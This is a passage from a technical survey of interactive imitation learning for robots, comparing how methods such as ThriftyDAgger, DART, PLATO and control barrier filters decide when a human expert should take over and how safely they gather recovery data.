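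The folding data totaled 37 hours: 21.9 for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. The corrections were collected in that order, and the paper attributes the decrease to skills that carry over from one item to the next. That is plausible, but towels may also be easier to fold than shirts.

In 80 trials, the robot had to take a garment from a basket, spread it out and fold it. It succeeded in 92.5% of them, compared with 76.3% for π0, an existing model fine-tuned for the same four tasks. On towels, the success rates were 100% and 55%. The corrections may have contributed, but the two models also differ in design and earlier training. With the same shirt-folding data, increasing the earlier training from 500 to 5,000 hours raised the success rate of *DeMaVLA*'s model from 55% to 100%. The paper doesn't include a version trained without the corrections, which would show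 how much they added. It also doesn't report how many rounds of correction there were or how often the operator stepped in.

A trial counted as a failure if it took more than five minutes or the garment fell off the table. It could therefore count as a success even if the arm moved dangerously.

### What a falling takeover rate can mean

The takeover rate, which *DeMaVLA* uses to judge whether the robot needs more data, can fall because the novice makes fewer mistakes or because the human responds to fewer of them. In this invented example, both happen:

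| | Early epoch | Late epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes per hour | 10 | 8 |
| Share that the human catches | 90% | 50% |
| Takeovers per hour | 9 | 4 |
| Mistakes that nobody catches, per hour | 1 | 4 |

The takeover rate falls by more than half and the novice has improved a little, but four times as many dangerous mistakes go uncorrected.

A supervisor could easily relax like this. Zhu and colleagues expect people to trust an improving novice to recover from small errors, which is why they raised the target tolerance over time. People also step in for reasons other than danger. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, takeovers tended to come when the robot had stopped making progress, so a lower takeover rate there could just mean the robot gets stuck less often.

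The rate also falls if a machine takes over the human's job. Lin and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning systems on five tasks with a real robot arm. In HIL-SERL, a human provides all the help during training, while the other three also have automatic helpers.

| System | Human intervention rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
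| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

AutoSERL needed a human about a quarter as often as HIL-SERL but succeeded less often. UniIntervene++ had the lowest intervention rate and the highest success rate, but its low intervention rate is partly due to its automatic helpers. To test the novice itself, Lin and colleagues regularly let it act for a while without the helpers, though a human can still stop it. The novice passes if it gets far enough along a demonstrated path without straying. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that fewer interventions may save money, but a robot that doesn't get the help it needs can become less safe.

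LfDI's four levels could make it easier to check why takeovers have become rarer. The novice has probably improved if most takeovers are still at level 1 or 2, but the human is probably waiting longer if more of them reach level 3 or 4. However, the human assigns these levels, so growing trust could affect them too. A supervisor could instead watch recordings from early and late epochs in random order, without knowing which is which, and mark where they would have stepped in.

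## Robots that call for help within a budget (2021 to 2026)

Human gating, as in HG-DAgger, requires one attentive person per robot. That is impractical for a warehouse with fifty robot arms, and a person who tries to watch several robots at once will miss things. In *robot-gated* methods, the person does other work and an automatic test determines when a robot needs help. SafeDAgger's disagreement classifier was an early test of this kind. Methods since 2021 also limit how often the robots interrupt, because every interruption takes time. If the test misses a problem, nobody may be watching the robot.

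### Two thresholds to stop rapid switching

A person who takes over a robot has to stop other work, reach the controls and find out what is going on. Hoque and colleagues, who developed LazyDAgger in 2021, therefore count switches as well as actions. If an average run has $C$ switches of control (in either direction) and $D$ expert actions, the supervisor's burden is

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost $20L + 20$. Two interventions of ten actions each provide the same amount of data for $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

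SafeDAgger tends to switch control frequently because it uses the same threshold to call the expert and to return control to the robot. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, the classifier is always right, and the discrepancy over five steps is 0.38, 0.42, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.38. Control then switches at every step after the first. LazyDAgger also calls the expert when the classifier predicts a discrepancy above 0.40, but it returns control only once the discrepancy falls below a lower threshold, say 0.10. In the example, the expert takes over at the second step and keeps control. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

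During an intervention, the program has both the novice's action and the expert's, so LazyDAgger measures the discrepancy between them directly instead of relying on the classifier. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data cover more of the surrounding states. This helps the novice learn, but when the classifier predicts trouble, the robot doesn't do exactly what the expert commands.

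On three simulated walking and running robots, with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger switched control between novice and expert 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger, and its novices performed at least as well. It didn't always save the expert time, because its interventions were longer. On the four-legged robot, it reduced the expert's total burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

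In another test, a real robot arm had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with a human ready to help but no further training. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's gate and in 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's. Control switched between the robot and the human 21 times with LazyDAgger and 53 times with SafeDAgger. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't call for help when its action was far from the expert's. SafeDAgger had three such failures. LazyDAgger's lower threshold can't prevent them, since it takes effect only after the expert has taken over. LazyDAgger also assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for help, which a car in traffic can't do.

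### ThriftyDAgger: doubt, risk and a budget

LazyDAgger requires an engineer to choose the thresholds without knowing how many calls for help they will cause. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates the thresholds from the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. It also adds a test for familiar but difficult places, such as the toll lane that EnsembleDAgger's doubt test misses. Disagreement alone doesn't identify these places either.

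ThriftyDAgger trains an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random sample of the expert's data. It measures novelty as the variance of the networks' outputs, averaged over all components of the action.

For risk, another network estimates how likely the novice is to finish the task from the current state:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbf{1}\{s_{t+k} \text{ is a goal state}\}\right], \qquad \text{risk} = 1 - Q$$

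A run ends at the goal, so at most one term of the sum is above zero. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.9999, so certain success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99. Risk is therefore close to the probability that the novice never reaches the goal. The network's training target is 1 for a goal state. For any other state, the target is $\gamma$ times the network's own estimate for the next state, assuming the novice acts there.

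This definition of risk leaves out damage. A robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the goal still counts as low-risk if it usually gets there. The estimate also requires examples of the novice's own successes and failures. To collect them in simulation, the team let the novice run for 10 episodes after every 2,000 training steps without the gate that is meant to protect the robot.

The expert takes over if doubt exceeds $\chi$ or risk exceeds $r_{\text{call}}$. The novice regains control when the squared discrepancy is below $\tau$ and the risk is below a stricter threshold, $r_{\text{return}}$. The discrepancy condition confirms that the robot is back in familiar states, where the risk estimate is more reliable.

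Suppose the budget is 10% and the novice has visited 20 states with these risks, in increasing order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.80

Two of the 20 values, or 10%, lie above 0.35, so $r_{\text{call}} = 0.35$. The median is 0.125, so $r_{\text{return}} = 0.125$. The program finds $\chi$ in the same way from the logged doubt values, and sets $\tau$ to the average discrepancy in states the expert visited. The robot then calls the expert in a state with a risk of 0.40, and the expert keeps control at least until the risk drops below 0.125.

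Each of the two tests is set to fire in 10% of states, the full budget, so if they fire independently, at least one fires in 19% of states. In the simulated experiment, the budget was 1%, and the reported call rates were 1.15% of steps for doubt and 0.79% for risk, nearly twice the budget in total.

### A ring, a cable and ten people

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Every method started with 30 human demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps with a human helping through a keyboard. An attempt failed if the arm hadn't finished after 175 actions.

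| Gate | Interventions | Steps by the human | Training runs completed | Novice's later success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 87 | 936 | 72 of 81 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the doubt test | 60 | 2,555 | 62 of 80 | 49% |

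ThriftyDAgger produced the best novice, but it collected 2.4 times as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so the comparison doesn't show that its calls were better timed than a human's own decisions about when to take over. The budget limited the number of calls, not their length, and with a budget of 1% the human still drove 42% of the time.

The column of completed training runs is the experiment's closest measure of safety during training, although it records unfinished runs rather than damage. The human gate had no failures and ThriftyDAgger had ten. Removing the risk test barely changed ThriftyDAgger's completion rate (89% instead of 88%). The test did improve the trained novice's performance, probably because the condition on returning control made interventions much longer.

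In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot used camera images to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The novice trained by behavior cloning failed all 15 attempts, while HG-DAgger's novice succeeded in 10 and ThriftyDAgger's in 12. With a human available after training, both of the latter succeeded in all 15 attempts, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

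In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated arms on the ring task. Between calls, they played a card-matching memory game, except with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots constantly. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

| Gate | Interventions | Tasks the three robots completed | Card pairs found | Steps each robot spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
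| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger improved human performance by 58% and robot performance by 80%, according to the paper's summary. The first figure is the increase in card pairs over LazyDAgger, from 20.9 to 33.0, and the second is the increase in completed tasks, from 5.1 to 9.2. Both measure how much work people and robots got done together, not safety.

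The waiting times matter more for safety. The three robots waited 25.8 steps each over 7.9 interventions in total, or about ten steps per intervention. The simulated arms stood still while they waited. The lane-keeping car moves at 20 metres per second, so at ten decisions per second it would travel 20 metres during a ten-step wait.

### A budget follows the staff, not the danger

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds relative to the novice's past performance, so help falls furthest short of need when the novice is worst. Suppose an early novice's logged risks are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A 10% budget then sets $r_{\text{call}}$ at 0.95, and unless the doubt test happens to fire, the robot continues alone from states in which it will fail nine times out of ten. If a later novice's risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, and the robot calls for help in states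 that it would handle more than 90% of the time.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher during training than afterwards. Raising it during training would reduce the problem. But a lower budget at night would make the robot continue without help in some states where it would call for help during the day. A designer could add a fixed limit on risk above which the robot stops until an operator is free. This works only for machines that are safe when they stop, such as a robot arm over a table.

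When several people supervise a larger fleet of robots, they cannot help every robot at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score at every time step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching, and longer if the robot's priority is still high. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is free. All robots share one policy, which learns from every intervention.

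Ten people can help at most ten robots at a time. If each of 100 robots independently needs help 8% of the time, an average of eight will need help at once, but more than ten will need it about 18% of the time. The priority order then determines which robots go without help.

The paper recommends that people first help robots that have already failed and need a person to reset them, then robots with high uncertainty, and then robots that a separate network predicts are likely to fail. This order suits a factory, where a fallen robot does no work, but it is backwards for safety because a robot that is about to fall must wait until someone has picked up one that has already fallen. For an initial period, however, the system leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time demonstrating the task. Unlike ThriftyDAgger's risk, the likelihood of failure here refers to specific bad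 events, such as a fall or a dropped object, but the network needs recorded examples of these events to learn from.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, this order achieved up to 8.8 times the *return on human effort* of the alternatives. This return is the reward earned by the whole fleet divided by the human time spent, scaled by the number of people per robot. A fall lowers it only through lost work and the time taken to reset the robot. Resets became rarer on two walking tasks but more common on a third task, in which a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. Prompt resets probably gave a poor policy more chances to drop the cube.

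With four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the advantage was small. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which raised the robots' uncertainty and sent help to robots that didn't need it. The model also assumes that a supervisor understands a new robot's situation immediately, so it leaves out the burden of switching that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

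A doubt of 0.01 doesn't show how far the novice's action is likely to be from the expert's. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives such a warning a definite meaning. It puts an interval around a prediction, and the interval contains the right answer a chosen share of the time.

Suppose a program has predicted the expert's steering 99 times and then learned the true values. To cover the next value with 90% probability, it takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.12, and draws an interval of ±0.12 around its next prediction. This works even with a poor predictor, although the intervals will be wide, as long as the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

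Data collection violates this assumption, because retraining changes the novice and the novice's actions change the states. The expert may also start doing the task differently. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents ConformalDAgger, which keeps adjusting the interval as feedback arrives. In the simplest version of this idea, the half-width $q_t$ changes after every expert action:

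$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Adding up all the changes over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}$$

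If the prediction errors have an upper limit, so does $q$. The last term then shrinks towards zero and the share of misses approaches 10%, no matter how the states or the expert change.

It also requires an expert action at every step, which a robot-gated method is meant to avoid. When feedback is occasional, each update must be weighted by the inverse of the probability of receiving feedback. This probability must be known and above zero. The program cannot correct the interval where the expert never gives an action.

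ConformalDAgger asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. In one test, a robot arm wiped a whiteboard, first with an expert who always wiped in a straight line and then with one who switched to a zigzag. After the switch, the robot requested up to about 35 time steps of feedback, far more than with the unchanged expert. LazyDAgger made similar requests but not in every episode, and EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did not ask for more feedback. This shows that the interval can detect a change in what the expert wants, even though the straight wipe was no more dangerous than the zigzag.

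The car can crash even if the interval around the novice's action contains the expert's action 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, 90% coverage permits 100 misses, and if the car spends 20 of those steps beside a concrete barrier, all 20 may be misses. The car can also crash when the interval does contain the expert's action, because the car executes the novice's action. If the expert steers straight and the novice steers 0.15 towards the barrier, an interval of ±0.2 around the novice's action contains the expert's action while the car drives into the barrier.

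### Alarms from noise, force and lack of progress

Newer methods use different signals to decide when to call for help. *Diff-DAgger* is designed for diffusion policies, which learn to recover the expert's action from a copy with random noise added. At each step, the robot adds noise to the action it is about to execute and measures how well the network recovers it. A large error triggers a call. Because a diffusion policy can represent two good actions separately, a choice between them need not trigger a call, though it can with an ensemble.

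*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to plug in connectors. The novice is trained to predict both the robot's movements and the forces on its hand. Fifty times a second, a program adds up the differences between the predicted and measured forces and torques. If the total exceeds a threshold, the robot pauses and a person demonstrates the insertion.

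In tests on five tasks, the team set the force alarm's threshold for each task so that it caught every failure. With those thresholds, 98.8% of its alarms were genuine, but this figure depends on how often the robot fails. Without corrections, the robot plugged in a real USB connector only 4% of the time, so sounding an alarm in every run would have been right about 96% of the time. The real two-pin plug was a better test, since the robot inserted it 68% of the time. On that task, all the force alarms were genuine, compared with 36% to 50% of alarms from three other signals.

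The alarm can only fire after the plug has touched something unexpected. In this task there is still time to recover, because the arm yields under pressure and the person can lift the plug and start again. The same alarm would come too late for the lane-keeping car, because its first unexpected contact would be the crash.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) monitors progress with a separate large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. An alarm sounds if the estimate falls almost steadily over the last 75 steps, by at least 5 percentage points from its peak, or if it shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps. The first condition detects dropped objects, and the second detects repeated failed grasps. Retraining the novice doesn't affect the progress model, so the settings can stay the same from one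 epoch to the next.

On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Raising balanced accuracy from 80% to 95% delayed the average alarm in failed runs from about 20% of the time limit to between 30% and 45%. In simulation, neither condition can trigger an alarm in the first 75 steps, or 7.5 seconds at the car's ten decisions per second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reacts to failures instead of anticipating them, which limits its use where the risks are high or recovery is difficult.

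They also compared it with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger on a real arm, with 20 runs for each trained policy. A person judged whether an expert could still have rescued the robot when the alarm went off. The paper's score is the share of runs that succeeded or were still recoverable, divided by one plus the share of runs with an alarm. In some cases, only one set of whole-number counts fits both the published score and the success rate. The counts below were worked out this way, assuming both figures come from the same 20 runs, as the paper indicates.

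| Task | Gate | Runs the novice completed | Alarms in those runs | Failed runs without a timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove two objects from a basket, before retraining | Reward-DAgger | 15 | 9 | 0 of 5 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 15 | 13 | 0 of 5 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 15 | 8 to 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Put a marker in a cup, after one round | Reward-DAgger | 6 | 0 | 4 of 14 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 of 15 |
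| | Diff-DAgger | 7 | 0 | 10 of 13 |

Li and colleagues write that Reward-DAgger rarely interrupted successful runs, but it apparently interrupted 9 of 15 on the first task. On the second task it gave no false alarms, but in four failing runs it raised no alarm while the robot could still recover. ThriftyDAgger missed fewer of those failures but interrupted more successful runs. None of the three methods was reliable on both tasks, and 20 runs are too few for a firm ranking.

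The trained novices also performed similarly. After two rounds, the novice trained with Reward-DAgger had the highest success rate on two of the four real tasks, tied for the highest on a third and came second on the remaining one.

### Learning which helper to use

UniIntervene++, by Lin and colleagues, replaces fixed thresholds with a network that learns, during reinforcement learning, what should control the robot next. The options are the novice, a controller that steers back towards a demonstrated path, and a scripted routine that can, for instance, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. The network estimates the future reward from each available option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The reward is given for completing the task, minus a penalty for each use of a helper and for long turns. This reward doesn't penalise dangerous movements that don't affect success.

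On a task where the arm had to move a ring, the novice's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88%. Replacing the learned choice with fixed probabilities lowered final success to 75%. The rule therefore adapts to the novice's ability, unlike a fixed budget. But over five tasks, helpers and humans together controlled 56% of all training steps, and humans alone controlled 0.77%.

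Lin and colleagues don't report how often the network called a helper unnecessarily or failed to call one in time. The network can't call a person, so people had to notice unsafe states themselves. They stepped in mainly early in training, when the novice got into such states. The 0.77% therefore covers only the time a human was in control and excludes the time someone had to spend watching.

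## Recovery data without an unchecked novice in control (2016 to 2026)

Robot-gated methods let the novice act until a test detects a problem, so if the test misses one, the partly trained novice can drive into danger. But DAgger-style collection uses the novice mainly to reach states that the expert would avoid, and there are other ways to reach them. A computer can disturb the expert's commands so that the expert has to recover, or a planner can steer roughly where the novice would have gone.

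### DART: noise in the expert's commands

In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), the expert drives while a computer adds random noise to every command. For example, the expert might steer straight, but the noise turns the car two degrees left and the expert has to bring it back. The dataset stores the action the expert intended, so the novice learns the correction without the error. Unlike the drone pilot of 2012, the expert can feel the vehicle respond, although the noise makes the response imprecise.

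The noise should resemble the novice's own mistakes. DART fits it in four steps:

1. The novice trains on all the demonstrations so far.
2. A program compares the novice's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations of $T$ steps, and averages over those demonstrations:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat{\pi}(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat{\pi}(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

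3. The program rescales this estimate:

$$\Sigma^{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\text{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})}\,\hat{\Sigma}$$

4. The expert gives more demonstrations, with Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma^{\alpha}$ added to the commands.

The trace, $\text{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})$, is the novice's average squared error summed over all commands. The designer sets $\alpha$ to a guess at the total squared error the finished novice will make when it runs on its own. The designer has to guess because the second step measures errors in states the expert reached, where the novice is probably most accurate.

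Suppose the car has one command, its steering angle, and on five held-out steps the novice differs from the expert by 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1 degrees. The average squared error is 2, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees. If the designer expects three times as much squared error from the novice on its own, then $\alpha = 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$. The variance rises to 6 and the standard deviation to 2.4 degrees. With a single command, $\hat{\Sigma}$ cancels out of the rescaling formula and the variance is $\alpha/T$. With several commands, $\hat{\Sigma}$ determines how the noise is divided among them.

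The noise is independent at each step, but a novice may repeat the same mistake. At 20 metres per second, a novice that always points the car one degree to the left moves it 70 centimetres sideways in two seconds. Random one-degree errors over the same 20 steps partly cancel and typically move it about 16 centimetres, even before the expert corrects them. Even noise of the right size can therefore miss states that a biased novice will reach.

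Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise brings the demonstrations closer to the novice's own runs than behaviour cloning does. They measure closeness by *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. For cloning, the divergence is infinite if the novice takes any action that a deterministic expert never would, and Gaussian noise makes it finite. The result therefore supports adding noise but doesn't show how much to add. It also assumes that the noise doesn't change the expert's behaviour, which Laskey and colleagues admit may be false for people.

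In simulation, DART's novices matched DAgger's on four walking and running robots, while behaviour cloning did worse on two of them. On the humanoid, noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during collection, whereas the policies DAgger executed earned over 80% less than the expert. Part of that gap may arise because DAgger began retraining after a single humanoid demonstration, from which it kept 50 samples, while DART collected 50 demonstrations first. Unfitted noise of equal strength in every command did poorly. Randomly shaped noise could match DART if its total size was right, which suggests the size matters more than the shape.

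Four people then taught a real robot to push objects aside to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded in 79% of tests when trained with $\alpha$ set to three times the measured error, 72% with six times, and 49% with cloning. The drop at the higher setting may mean that the noise was too strong for people to handle. The experiment didn't include DAgger, and the paper doesn't report whether the noise caused any collisions.

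### Noise beside a barrier

DART applies the same noise distribution everywhere on the road, much as DAgger uses the same coin toss everywhere to choose between expert and novice. If the expert is driving at 20 metres per second, parallel to a concrete barrier ten centimetres away, a command that points the car 2.9 degrees towards the barrier closes the gap in a tenth of a second, before the expert can react. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees turns the car at least that far towards the barrier on about 2% of steps, and noise with a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees does so on about 12%.

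An expert who knows about the noise would keep further from the barrier. This is safer, but the data then contain no examples of driving close to it, which the novice may need if the road is narrow.

In the driving study from *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, noise led to almost as many infractions during collection as random switching did, even though a person was always in charge. A program disturbed the car's heading by up to 30 degrees every five frames. This noise was cruder than DART's because it wasn't fitted to the novice's errors.

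### Adding the noise after the drive

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds noise to the recordings rather than to the expert's controls. The novice still drives and an expert takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger, so the method avoids only the additional danger of disturbing the robot while the expert is acting.

Around each recorded takeover, a program generates states that the novice might drift into, and labels each with a smooth movement back to the expert's recorded path. It is again difficult to choose how far from the path these states should lie. DART needs a guess, $\alpha$, which Wang and Kantor replace with a measurement in simulation.

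Their novice is a diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise. If the program adds a little noise to the expert's action and the novice removes it, the result stays close to the expert's action. With more noise, the result moves towards what the novice would have done alone. The simulated robot follows such blends at 13 strengths, and the program measures how far from the expert's path it settles. It then fits the curve

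$$x = \frac{W\nu}{\nu + k(1-\nu)}$$

where $x$ is the distance, $\nu$ is the share of noise (between 0 and 1) and $k$ is the strength of the expert's pull relative to the novice's. $W$ is the distance at $\nu = 1$, when the novice has full control. For example, if $W = 4$ and $k = 3$, the robot settles at a distance of 1 when $\nu = 0.5$ and at 3 when $\nu = 0.9$. The program extrapolates to $\nu = 1$ because an unguided novice soon strays so far that its distance from the path means little. In DART's rescaling formula, the squared length of $W$ then takes the place of $\alpha/T$.

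Wang and Kantor tested this on a flat, three-jointed arm among obstacles and on a more realistic simulated arm that had to reach an engine lever. A path planner served as the expert. Cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time on the flat arm and 58.0% on the lever task.

| Training method | Flat arm, 1 round | Flat arm, 5 rounds | Engine lever, 1 round | Engine lever, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 87.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
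| HG-DAgger with hand-picked noise | 82.7% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 89.3% | 68.8% | 63.4% |

On the flat arm, the measured noise improved on HG-DAgger by an average of 2.8 percentage points. It matched the best of five fixed noise levels, which a designer could find only by trying them all. The lever results are less certain because they come from three training runs, with standard errors of four to six points. Most failures there were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers provided little data to add noise to.

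These success rates are for novices after training. Wang and Kantor don't report collisions during collection or mention checking the generated return paths for obstacles. In a narrow passage, such a path could teach the arm to cut across a corner.

### PLATO: a planner that stays close to the novice

*PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) never lets the novice act during training. A *model-predictive controller* flies the drone. At each step, it uses a model of the drone's motion to plan ahead, executes the first command of its plan and then plans again. To visit states that the novice would visit, it chooses its action distribution $\pi$ to minimise

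$$J_t(\pi \mid s_t) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)$$

The term $J_t$ is the expected cost of the rest of the flight, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the novice's action distribution. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives behaviour cloning of the controller, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the controller act as the novice would, as in DAgger with $\beta = 0$. The training label is the action the controller would have chosen with $\lambda = 0$.

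A simplified version with one steering angle shows why this is safer than a coin toss. Let the planner's best angle be $a^*$, the novice's $a_{\text{nov}}$, and let cost rise as $c(a-a^*)^2$ away from the best angle. If the penalty for differing from the novice is $\lambda(a - a_{\text{nov}})^2$, the car executes

$$a = \frac{c\,a^* + \lambda\,a_{\text{nov}}}{c + \lambda}$$

Suppose the planner prefers to steer 2 degrees right, the novice prefers 4 degrees left, and $\lambda = 1$. On an open road, where an error does little harm, $c$ might be 0.5, and the car steers 2 degrees left. Beside a barrier on the left, with $c = 20$, it steers 1.7 degrees right. The novice has less influence where its error would do more harm, whereas $\beta$ and DART's noise don't depend on the danger.

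Kahn and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly through a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and a forest at 2 metres per second. PLATO crashed less than once per training iteration on average, about as rarely as when its controller ran without the term that keeps it near the novice. DAgger crashed substantially more often once $\beta$ fell. When training moved from the canyon to the forest partway through, DAgger crashed many times because its novice had never seen a tree, but PLATO still averaged less than one crash per iteration. PLATO's final novices flew about as long between crashes as DAgger's, or longer.

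Each iteration was only two minutes of flight, however, so just under one crash per iteration would still mean almost 30 crashes an hour. The controller penalizes closeness to an obstacle along with errors in speed and height, but no hard limit keeps the drone clear.

Kahn and colleagues also prove that the novice's expected cost grows linearly with $T$, as in DAgger's theorem, if the expert can recover quickly from the novice's mistakes. But the proof requires the controller's KL divergence from the novice to be of order $1/T^2$ in every state, including states where the novice is about to crash. In practice, they raised $\lambda$ only until the controller's own cost began to increase. The controller was safe in the experiments because it could depart from the novice, even though the learning guarantee requires it to stay close.

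### Stopping before a wall

A formal guarantee needs a condition that rules out failure at every step. One way to state it is a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is at least zero inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The set must contain no failure states. From every state in the set, some available action must also satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1$$

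If the robot takes such an action every time, $h$ never becomes negative, so the robot stays in the set. With $\gamma = 1$, the next state only has to be inside the set, while a smaller $\gamma$ makes the robot approach the edge more gradually.

A *safety filter* takes a proposed action and executes the nearest action that meets the condition. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) describes how such filters find this action by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

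Suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall $x$ metres ahead and can brake at up to 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so

$$h(x, v) = x - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

Take $\gamma = 1$ and ten decisions per second. If the novice wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter does the following:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ now | Acceleration the filter executes |
|---|---|---|
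| 60 m | 20 | 2 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 42.5 m | 2.5 | 1.2 m/s² |
| 41 m | 1 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 39 m | −1 | None is safe |

If the car is 42.5 metres from the wall and accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it will be 40.5 metres from the wall but need 40.8 metres to stop. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration.

Unlike a discrepancy test, the filter doesn't depend on what the expert would do. At 40 metres it brakes even if an inattentive expert would accelerate along with the novice.

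The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in $h$. On a wet road, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. The filter still doesn't require full braking until the car is 40 metres from the wall, so the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

For a wall and a brake, $h$ is easy to write down, but Dai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Control Barrier Function Refinement*, call constructing a valid $h$ a well-known challenge, particularly when the safe region has an awkward shape. If $h$ is learned from data, the filter is subject to covariate shift too, because it changes the robot's actions and therefore the states the robot visits. The usual remedy is to drive with the filter, label the new states and retrain, but *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* warns that driving with a half-trained filter may be unsafe.

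### SAFE-GIL: steering the expert towards danger

*Reachability analysis* computes the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that assigns every state a value $V(s)$, the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if the controller keeps that margin as large as possible while a disturbance makes it as small as possible. From states with $V(s) \leq 0$, no controller can prevent failure under that disturbance. In the braking example, with no disturbance, $V$ equals $h$ for a moving car, because full braking leaves it exactly $h$ metres from the wall.

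SAFE-GIL uses $V$ to push the expert closer to danger, whereas a filter would use it to keep the robot away. At every step, a program adds the disturbance that lowers $V$ fastest, with a strength drawn at random between zero and a maximum. The dataset stores the expert's intended action, as in DART, so it contains many recoveries from near-collisions.

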